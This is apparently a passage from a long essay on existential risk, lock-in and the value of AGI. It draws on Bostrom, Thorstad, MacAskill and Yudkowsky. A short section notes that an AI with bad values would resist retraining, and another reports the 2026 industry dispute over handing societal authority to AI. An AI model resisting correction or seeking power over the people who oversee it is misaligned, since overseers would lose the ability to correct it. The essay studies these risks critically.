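Even if every AI system does what its owner wants, competition between owners could push human values aside. Bostrom warned in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, that beings who spend time on art, play or love might lose out to others who devote everything to growing and copying themselves. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success, and AI development has all three because companies try many designs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Competing companies and armies could therefore end up with AI systems that are good at gaining power and have little concern for people.

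MacAskill and Moorhouse expect similar pressure on countries. A country that protects its environment, or gives legal rights to digital minds, may grow more slowly than others and then lower its standards to keep up. They compare the possible fate of digital minds to that of farmed chickens. Breeders have made broiler chickens grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and the birds have no say in it. The owners of digital minds would likewise profit from making them as productive as possible, whether or not the minds could suffer.

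People could stop this selection if they could coordinate. They might allow only approved AI designs, which would remove most of the variation, or agree to divide resources so that faster growth no longer brought more power. This might not require a government. One of the possible singletons Bostrom describes is a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another preferentially. If enough people and AI systems adopted it, anyone who ignored it would be at a disadvantage, so selection would favour the code.

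AI might also make coordination more attractive. If a well-managed transition would make everyone far richer, a country could gain more from a modest share of that wealth than from a risky attempt to take it all. But a few holdouts could undo an agreement. A group that starts with a thousandth of the world's economy and grows by 10% a year would overtake a society growing by 2% a year in just over 90 years. The coordinated society would have to restrain such groups, or at least be able to defend what it has against a much larger economy.

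### Threats that nobody can take back

Rapid technological change can give countries a reason to start a war they would otherwise avoid. If a nuclear power is about to complete an effective missile defence, its rivals may attack while they can still do damage. A leading country may also attack a rival that is about to overtake it. Both temptations come from shifts in the balance of power and would fade once no country could expect a decisive new invention.

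Commitments could last much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a government could use AI to commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt its own people. At present, an attacker might hope that the victim's leaders would hold back because firing their missiles would no longer save anyone. A machine that was certain to fire would remove that hope and make a deliberate attack less likely.

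An irrevocable system also removes the people who might notice a mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and an officer named Vasily Arkhipov persuaded him not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Suppose an irrevocable system cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. If a mistaken retaliation is as bad as an attack, the system still makes the world more dangerous when it responds to false alarms more often than about once every 1,100 years.

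Governments could also make irrevocable demands. For example, two powers might both want the Moon's resources. If one commits itself to fight anyone else who mines there, and its rival finds out in time, the rival's best choice is to stay away. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, without waiting to learn what the other has done. If both commit at once, they are bound to fight a war that neither wants. Such commitments could outlive the governments that made them and the reasons for making them.

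Threats of mass killing would favour the most reckless groups, because a group that cares about many people's lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. If blackmail with engineered pathogens became a reliable way to gain power, groups that care about nobody could end up with more and more of it.

But the same technology could also make peace agreements binding. AI negotiators could share their governments' secrets with each other and then forget everything except the agreement, like the AI weapons inspectors that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest. The United States and China could also promise in advance that whichever of them developed superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The two countries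 would have to sign before it was clear who would win, because after that the winner would have no reason to. Irrevocable commitments could therefore make either peace or danger permanent, depending largely on which kind governments make first.

### Does settling space make humanity safer?

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". According to Thorstad, the astronomer Milan Ćirković considers space settlement the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. If a disaster killed everyone on one planet, people elsewhere could survive and eventually resettle it.

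Founding new settlements could greatly improve a civilisation's chance of survival, even if the risk to each settlement never falls. Suppose each settlement founds a new one every 1,000 years on average, and dies out after 10,000 years on average, independently of the others. By a standard result about growing populations, a civilisation that starts with one settlement has a 90% chance of surviving for as long as it has room to expand. If it starts with three, the chance is 99.9%.

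This result requires the disasters to be independent. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are, but Thorstad notes that, by Ord's estimates, natural risks make up very little of the total. He doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to Mars. He accepts that distances of many light years might give other settlements time to prepare, but he expects humanity to take many millennia to spread that far. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that even a Martian colony able to feed a million settlers would take at least a century to build.

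AGI could make space settlement much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a spacecraft could carry information and self-copying machinery instead of people. Launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute, and such probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade. This weakens Thorstad's objection about timing. But the probes would probably run copies of the same few AI systems, so any hidden flaw would spread with them.

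Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that space settlement would increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Some of the technology is dangerous in itself, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids for this reason. Distance would also make it harder to keep the peace. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so settlements around different stars could not negotiate during a crisis or quickly check whether others were keeping a treaty.

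The race to claim territory could be dangerous even before anyone leaves the solar system. Russia increased its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that claimed most of the rest could dominate other countries without attacking anyone. Those countries would have a reason to stop it while they still could.

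Once settled, star systems might be fairly peaceful. They are so far apart that attacking one from another would take a lot of resources and gain the attacker little. Defenders could also surround their system with dust, which would destroy almost any ship arriving at close to the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that nobody may send settlers beyond the solar system for now, so that humanity has time to work out rules with the help of superintelligence.

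Spreading through the galaxy would protect humanity from local disasters. But JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that some catastrophes could spread through an entire galaxy, and that every new settlement adds another group that might start one. One example is a self-copying machine that hunts down life. If each of a million settlements had a 1 in a billion chance per century of releasing something like this, the galaxy would face a 0.1% risk per century and a 63% chance of catastrophe within 100,000 years.

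JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until humanity has a system of government that can prevent this. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause such a catastrophe, observe anyone who tried, and be impossible to overthrow. JordanStone admits that much of this "basically" describes God. The proposal extends Bostrom's case for global policing to a galaxy and carries the same danger of tyranny.

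A commenter on the post replies that a civilisation able to capture the energy of a whole star would be nearly impossible to destroy, unless current physics is deeply wrong. The commenter considers galaxy-wide catastrophes unlikely but worth taking seriously. Self-copying machines don't require new physics, though, so the disagreement is about whether defenders with a star's energy could always stop them. JordanStone guesses there is a 75% chance that such machines could end a galactic civilisation, but nobody has any evidence to base an estimate on.

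### Limits that no government controls

Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a bubble of a more stable state could form and expand at the speed of light, destroying all matter it reached. No warning could travel faster than the bubble. Calculations suggest that this "vacuum decay" is extremely unlikely to happen naturally, even over a period as long as the age of the universe. The greater worry is that advanced technology could trigger it. JordanStone puts the chance that it is physically possible at 50%.

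A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could reduce the risk of extinction to zero, since no single disaster could reach them all. But flying apart would by itself only delay extinction, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would eventually catch a probe travelling at 99% of that speed. If the probe had a ten light-year lead, this would take about 1,000 years.

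The commenter's other argument is better. In 100 to 150 billion years, the universe's accelerating expansion will cut off our local group of galaxies from everything beyond it. After that, no disaster could spread between regions, but no region could resettle another. If each faced the same constant risk, all would eventually perish. Even with a thousand regions, the last one would survive on average only about seven and a half times as long as a typical one.

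Alien civilisations might start a catastrophe too, and no human authority could prevent it. JordanStone concludes that if aliens exist, humanity has no long-term future, but also allows that they might be benevolent or agree to restrain one another. Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be here to notice if a bubble had already arrived.

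Usable energy will also run out, so no civilisation can survive for ever. Stars will probably stop forming in about 100 trillion years, and a civilisation would then have to live on the energy it had stored. A 50% chance of lasting until then would require an average existential risk of about 1 in 1.4 trillion per century.

### Which dangers would end?

At technological maturity, some of these dangers would end completely, and others would only change.

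| Source of danger | What would end at technological maturity | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Faster invention | Unexpected new weapons | Use of weapons that people already know how to make |
| Later AI systems | New abilities that existing safeguards do not cover | Someone building a type of AI already known to be dangerous |
| Competition | The advantage of adopting a new technology first | Faster growth for those who care about nothing else |
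| Conflict | Attacks to forestall a rival's breakthrough | Disputes, false alarms and old commitments |
| Space settlement | The risks of untested spacecraft and weapons | Wars over territory, and catastrophes that any one settlement could start |

Only the danger of invention itself is certain to end, because by definition it stops when there is nothing left to invent. Later AI systems would become much safer if most failures came from new abilities, but not if any group could still use old instructions to build a dangerous system. How soon either danger ends depends on how much remains to be discovered, which nobody knows.

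Competition, conflict and the dangers of settling space recur because many independent groups keep making their own choices. More technology would not end that, but coordination might if it covered every group able to cause a catastrophe, including those that had already left for other stars. A civilisation that waited until it was technologically mature to try this might have spread too far to coordinate. Even complete coordination among people would not remove the risk from aliens or from a natural collapse of the vacuum.

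## Can a lasting order stay open to correction?

Universal coordination could end many of these dangers, but only if it lasted, and an order built to last could also preserve its founders' mistakes. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They add that most random changes to a set of values would make it worse, so an AI whose values drifted at random would be no safer.

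An AI with bad values would also resist correction. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that valued slavery would likewise judge retraining by its current values and refuse it. Any method that can preserve a good goal for a million years can also preserve a bad one.

An order that stays open to correction may also change for the worse. Suppose a world authority bans a weapon that could kill everyone, and voters can repeal the ban. If there is even a 1% chance per century that they repeal it and someone then uses the weapon, humanity has practically no chance of surviving a million years. Making the ban permanent would remove that risk, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it, such as wording that also outlawed the only means of deflecting an asteroid.

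### Fixing the procedure instead of the outcome

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI systems would protect a procedure instead of a fixed goal. For example, they would stop enforcing a law if a valid vote repealed it, but not if a general or a hacker tried to repeal it. An order may need some stability of this kind to stay open to correction, because otherwise somebody could eventually seize control and make bad values permanent.

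Voters would make the decisions, but the founders would choose who can vote, what counts as a valid vote, and which rules no vote can change. Someone could capture this system without breaking its rules, for example by creating millions of new citizens who always agree with the government, or by controlling the AI advisers that voters rely on. The enforcers would then protect elections that could never remove the government. To prevent this, the founders would have to write rules about new citizens and advisers too, and so settle more in advance.

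They could also slow change down. Suppose a proposal has to win three votes in a row, held 20 years apart, and the results are independent. A harmful proposal with a 5% chance of winning each vote would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. But a good reform with a 60% chance of winning each vote would succeed in only 22% of attempts, and would take more than 250 years on average. And if somebody revived the harmful proposal every 60 years, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in a million years. Later voters could repair most such mistakes, so the order needs its strongest protection against irreversible changes, including any that would end voting.

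### Coherent extrapolated volition

Another approach is to ask what people would want if they understood more. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his "volition" is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, roughly as follows:

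1. The AI predicts what the people now alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
2. It gives less weight to wishes that are hard to predict, that contradict themselves, or that are so far from a person's present views that the person could not understand them.
3. It looks for strong agreement. This is not a majority vote, since a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.
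4. It acts on that agreement, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.
5. If the predictions are too chaotic, it asks a programmer what to do or shuts itself down.

This procedure is meant only as a starting point. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all, the system would replace itself. Yudkowsky contrasts this with proposals to give an AI a short list of moral principles, which provide no way out if the programmers chose the wrong ones. He came to doubt his own rules about agreement within two days of writing them, because he realised that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it.

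Predicted versions of everyone alive at the start therefore make the decisions. The programmers choose in advance whose minds to include, what counts as an improved version of a person, and how to combine the wishes. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no more influence than anyone else, but he concedes that their choices could make a huge difference. Different starting definitions might develop into different final ones, each best by its own standard.

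A dishonest programmer could alter the definitions and claim to carry out humanity's deepest wishes. Public protest would not expose the fraud, because an honest system would also sometimes overrule people's present opinions. Yudkowsky himself warns against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests.

One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. But Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition if it led to that. A judge chosen today could similarly veto moral progress. Yudkowsky did not settle whether the system would need such a judge.

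### A long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then take as long as it needs to work out for itself what kind of future it wants, and only then pursue that future. He calls the middle stage the long reflection.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many futures would still be open. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

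Humanity as a whole would reflect and decide through argument that might last for centuries. The main rule to set in advance is a ban on irreversible steps, such as a rush to claim other star systems. Somebody would have to enforce the ban, judge which steps are irreversible, and announce when the reflection was over. A group with those powers could end the reflection when its side was winning, or prolong it to stay in charge.

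Hanson considers the reflection a bad idea. He argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a much stronger and more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small minority could then prolong it forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to postpone.

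This objection is strong against a pause on all lasting change, but weaker against postponing a few specific steps, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for settlement beyond the solar system. Ordinary culture and politics could continue in the meantime, though they would gradually change the people doing the reflecting.

### Limited and expiring commitments

A commitment can also be limited in scope. States might permanently ban a few weapons and leave everything else to ordinary politics. Groups with very different values can agree that some catastrophes must never happen, so such a ban settles much less than a full constitution would. The states that sign would decide what to ban, but the enforcers would need to inspect every place where someone could build the weapons, and whoever controlled the enforcers could use that power for other purposes.

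A commitment can also have an end date, and MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The US constitution contained one that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment could lift the restriction early. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the clause had been permanent and incorruptible machines had enforced it, the trade might never have ended. Slavery itself had no end date, and it took a civil war to abolish it.

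The governments that sign an AI-enforced treaty with an expiry date would set its terms and length, and their successors would decide whether to renew it. But the people who benefit from the treaty might use the time before it expires to become powerful enough to force a renewal, just as a regime secure for ten years might find a way to secure the next 20.

An end date is also a poor choice for a ban on something that could kill everyone, because the ban could lapse at each renewal. End dates make more sense for rules on matters such as the division of resources, where a lapse would be less dangerous than a permanent mistake.

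### Would reflection lead people to agree?

Reflection would be most useful if it led people to the same conclusions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that it probably would not. People with different worldviews now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which help with almost any goal. But once technology has provided plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, while someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what you want might see little value in those minds.

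People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

Much of the moral progress of recent centuries happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a lasting order would correct its mistakes. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers might also design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain, even if the servitude is wrong. Modern people also judge history by their own values, so it is not surprising that history seems to them to have moved towards those values.

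Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause some moral disagreements. But people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. Even a sound argument may fail to persuade people if it takes too long to understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

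They also argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If they don't, nothing guarantees that people who start with different intuitions will end up with the same values. Even two people who want the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. With 20 such questions and an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all of them only 12% of the time.

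The disagreement matters so much to MacAskill and Moorhouse because they think very few futures are close to the best possible, so even a small moral error could lose most of the value. If many different futures were nearly as good as possible, people could disagree and still do well. Groups might also trade. Those who want a familiar kind of utopia could have the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, provided nobody had already made the trade impossible.

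### Can a starting procedure be neutral?

If everyone would eventually agree, a biased procedure might only delay that agreement, but otherwise its biases could decide the outcome. For example, any process of reflection has to balance people's first intuitions against simple, general theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call choices like this "free parameters", and people with different values would set them differently.

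The choice of participants matters at least as much. Coherent extrapolated volition starts with living humans, so animals and AI systems count only if humans want them to. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has recognisably human values, with the idea that humanity should make way for a "worthy successor". An all-human electorate would probably favour "humanity forever", but one that included billions of AI systems might not. Delay also benefits whoever is doing well under present arrangements.

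Yudkowsky proposes choosing a starting procedure that people can later replace. He therefore rejected an AI that carries out each individual's own volition. People using a collective procedure could later choose to switch to an individual one, but separate individuals would have no way to redesign the system together. Whether people can replace a procedure is a useful test for comparing procedures, but they can correct a bias only if those it harms have some influence, and chimpanzees, for example, cannot vote to be included in a procedure that ignores them.

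### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

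Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a post in which he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if AI governed more efficiently. He distinguished this from letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer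 drug, which he often supports. He would consider limits where automation destroys many jobs or where AI builds its successors without meaningful supervision. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Rival executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that curing cancer while losing all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate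 adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a 2026 piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Amodei had already accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He says people share this expectation because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI lab thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI much better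 than everyone dying, though not his preferred outcome. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Other critics reject the choice the companies are offering. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks every alternative to a handover is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution but still decided itself what to do with their answers.

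None of these executives publicly defends government by AI, so they mainly disagree about whether automating one task after another leads there anyway. The comparison with self-driving cars works when people agree on what counts as success and can measure it, as with road deaths. It does not show who should decide how much freedom to give up for safety. People can take a task back from AI only while they still have the knowledge and power to do it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep the right to vote on every important question but depend on AI to explain what they are voting on.

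## How far must risk fall, and should AGI come sooner or later?

Moral reflection, repeated votes and expiring treaties all take time, which humanity will have only if existential risk falls soon and by a large amount. Thorstad quantifies both conditions using models he built to estimate the value of reducing existential risk. That value depends mostly on how dangerous later centuries will be.

### What one safer century is worth

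In the simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord, every century has the same value and the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. If people cut this century's risk by some fraction and leave later centuries as dangerous as before, the gain is that fraction of one century's value, whatever r is.

For example, at a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four further centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5. At 2%, humanity can expect 49, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is the same because halving a higher risk removes more danger but protects a shorter expected future, and these two effects cancel exactly.

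People who think risk is very high usually take this as a reason to prioritize reducing it. In the simple model, the level of risk doesn't affect the value of reducing it, and in most of Thorstad's variations, higher risk makes reduction less valuable. Suppose the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century if r is 20%, but 50 times as much if r is 0.2%. Growth makes survival more valuable mainly when risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

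Reducing the risk in every century helps more, but less than one might expect. If AGI cut the risk per century tenfold, from 20% to 2%, humanity's expected survival would rise from 400 years to about 4,900, which is still far short of a million.

### A short time of perils, then very low risk

Thorstad then considers a time of perils that ends. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, r the risk in each, and q the risk per century afterwards. The expected number of future centuries is

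[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − q)/q.

The chance of getting through the dangerous period is (1 − r)ᴺ. The formula is a weighted average of two futures, one in which risk stays at r and one in which it has already fallen to q. It gives about 6,400 centuries if there are two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each and later risk is 0.01% per century, but only about four centuries if there are 50 dangerous ones, because humanity would almost certainly not reach the safe period.

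The table shows how many extra centuries humanity could expect if people cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's text gives the 160-century figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but by his own table and formula it belongs to 0.01%.

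He concludes that reducing risk today has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the later version of the paper, he compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a lot to improve it, while the second has practically no chance and would do better to enjoy the time left.

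AGI is the most obvious way to meet both conditions. If it ended the danger within one century and left a risk of 0.01%, the same cut would be worth 200 centuries. But Thorstad's argument does not cover this case, because he sets AI aside in a footnote to the 2022 paper and repeats the footnote in the 2023 version. His later *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that predictions that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, the dangerous period could be longer, but aligned AI that improved slowly might still lower risk in the end. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of another of his papers, on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk, he assumes that humanity is not in a time of perils and refers to the earlier paper for the reasons, but that paper rejects only the arguments that don't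 involve AI.

### How sure would a sceptic have to be?

Commenters on the forum version of Thorstad's paper objected that his argument requires extreme confidence. One, who gave the same reasons as Shulman for expecting risk to approach zero, wrote that it requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. The formula supports this. Someone who sees a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, should expect humanity to survive about 68 centuries instead of four.

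That person should still think humanity has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting a million years. The average is high because of a few very long futures. That average can justify work on reducing risk for people willing to act on small chances, but it doesn't mean safety is likely.

Another commenter pointed out that survival is evidence of lower risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. Humanity then has an 18% chance of lasting a million years, because the risk may be the lower one. At a constant 10%, which is about the average of the two, it would have practically no chance. People who had survived ten centuries should be about 90% confident that their risk was the lower one. This is a good reason not to project one average risk into the far future, but survival changes only people's estimates of the risk, not the risk itself.

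Some commenters also debated what to expect before considering any particular technology. Risk seems to have been low for most of history and may be high now. One commenter thought it would be no stranger for risk to fall again than to stay high, and asked whether someone waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century should expect a world as dangerous as ours. Another replied that the sleeper's survival already makes low risk more likely. If large changes in risk are rare, the present danger might persist. The second commenter also thought the question shouldn't be discussed without considering technology carefully, because technology drives the risk.

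### Wisdom and wealth

Greater wisdom might end the time of perils if AI did not. Ord hopes that our civilisation will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much difference this could make. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be 20. Cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% means reducing it by a factor of 2,000. These factors are only loosely comparable, because a government that cared 20 times as much about a danger might reduce it by much more or much less than a factor of 20. But nobody has described how wisdom would reduce risk so much within a few centuries.

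Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) gives a more precise argument, which Thorstad considers among the best. Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one sector that makes consumer goods and another that produces safety. The output of each depends on its workers and its technology. If C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety, existential risk is proportional to

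Cᵐ / Hⁿ,

where m measures how strongly consumption raises risk and n how strongly safety lowers it.

As people get richer, another holiday or car adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A rational society would therefore move workers into safety. If m and n are both 1, raising the share of workers in safety from 1% to 10% divides the risk by 11. But if m is 1.5 and n is 1, growing both sectors tenfold more than triples the risk, so safety has to grow much faster than consumption for risk to fall.

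Aschenbrenner proves that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and m is not much larger than n, the best allocation of workers drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk might rise for some time first, as pollution often does when a poor country industrialises.

There is also an economic argument for speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that in Aschenbrenner's model faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it raises risk for a while, because the dangerous phase ends sooner. For example, a risk of 1% a year for 100 years leaves a 37% chance of survival, while 2% a year for 30 years leaves 55%.

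Thorstad's first main objection is that the model's proofs are about risk from consumption, while most pessimists blame new technology such as AI and engineered pathogens. Both sectors in the model use technology, so the proofs don't automatically apply to it. Safety research can also be dangerous in itself, as with methods for deflecting asteroids. His second main objection is that societies rarely allocate resources in the best way. Each country would like others to pay for the world's safety, and politicians who soon face an election have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

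AGI might remove the shortage of workers, since a government could assign millions of AI researchers to safety within days. But it could assign them to weapons just as quickly. Aschenbrenner's result therefore supports the claim that a rich world could afford safety more strongly than the claim that it would choose to buy it.

### Eighteen premises

Bernard's *Charting the precipice*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises. Its conclusion is that reducing existential risk, especially from AI, is overwhelmingly more valuable than any other cause.

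| Part of the argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now | People can build AI that plans and understands its situation; they have strong incentives to use it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other risks are serious but don't destroy humanity first |
| Aligned AI makes risk very low | It can solve the other existential risks; it stops misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; no bad actors ever control it; no unforeseen danger destroys humanity |
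| The future is large and good | AI produces great value; human lives are good; animals' lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; humanity meets no aliens |
| Future lives count | Value adds up across lives; people do not heavily discount later lives |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, someone who gave each a 75% chance should give the conclusion a 0.56% chance. At 50% each, the conclusion's chance would be 0.0004%. Bernard offers these calculations only as an illustration, because the premises are correlated and some may not be necessary. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics and wars would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI.

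Much of the list is irrelevant to whether AGI would lower existential risk. If aligned AI turned out to be easy to build, several premises in the first row would be false, but AGI would be safer. The last row is about how much a long future matters, not whether humanity would have one. The answer depends mostly on the five premises in the second row. Someone who gives each of them a 75% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give a 24% chance that all five are true. At 90% each, the chance is 59%.

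Even those five are stricter than necessary. Humanity could survive a criminal gang with an obedient AI if stronger systems contained it. A low enough residual risk is also acceptable.

### Transition risk and residual risk

To see how far risk must fall, suppose AGI arrives soon, with a one-off transition risk and then a constant residual risk q per century. The expected number of centuries afterwards is the chance of a successful transition multiplied by (1 − q)/q.

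| Transition risk | Residual risk 1% per century | Residual risk 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 centuries | 9,000 centuries |
| 50% | 50 centuries | 5,000 centuries |

Raising the transition risk from 10% to 50% shortens the expected future by 44%, while raising the residual risk from 0.01% to 1% shortens it by 99%. If the transition risk is 10% and the residual risk is 1%, removing the transition risk would add 10 centuries, and halving the residual risk would add 90.

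This doesn't make a transition risk of 50% tolerable. Everyone alive would face that risk, and a long average future wouldn't help them if the catastrophe happened. Expected length is also a poor guide to how good the future would be, although a permanent dictatorship brought about by AGI belongs in the transition risk, because it counts as an existential catastrophe here.

The figures do show why a careful launch is not enough. A project could reduce the chance of misalignment almost to zero and still leave a world in which several governments keep building new weapons. But people today can probably do more about the transition to AGI, because it is closer and they know more about it. Their work on the transition may also reduce residual risk, for example if it leads to an arms control agreement before anyone has a decisive lead.

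### How long is it worth waiting?

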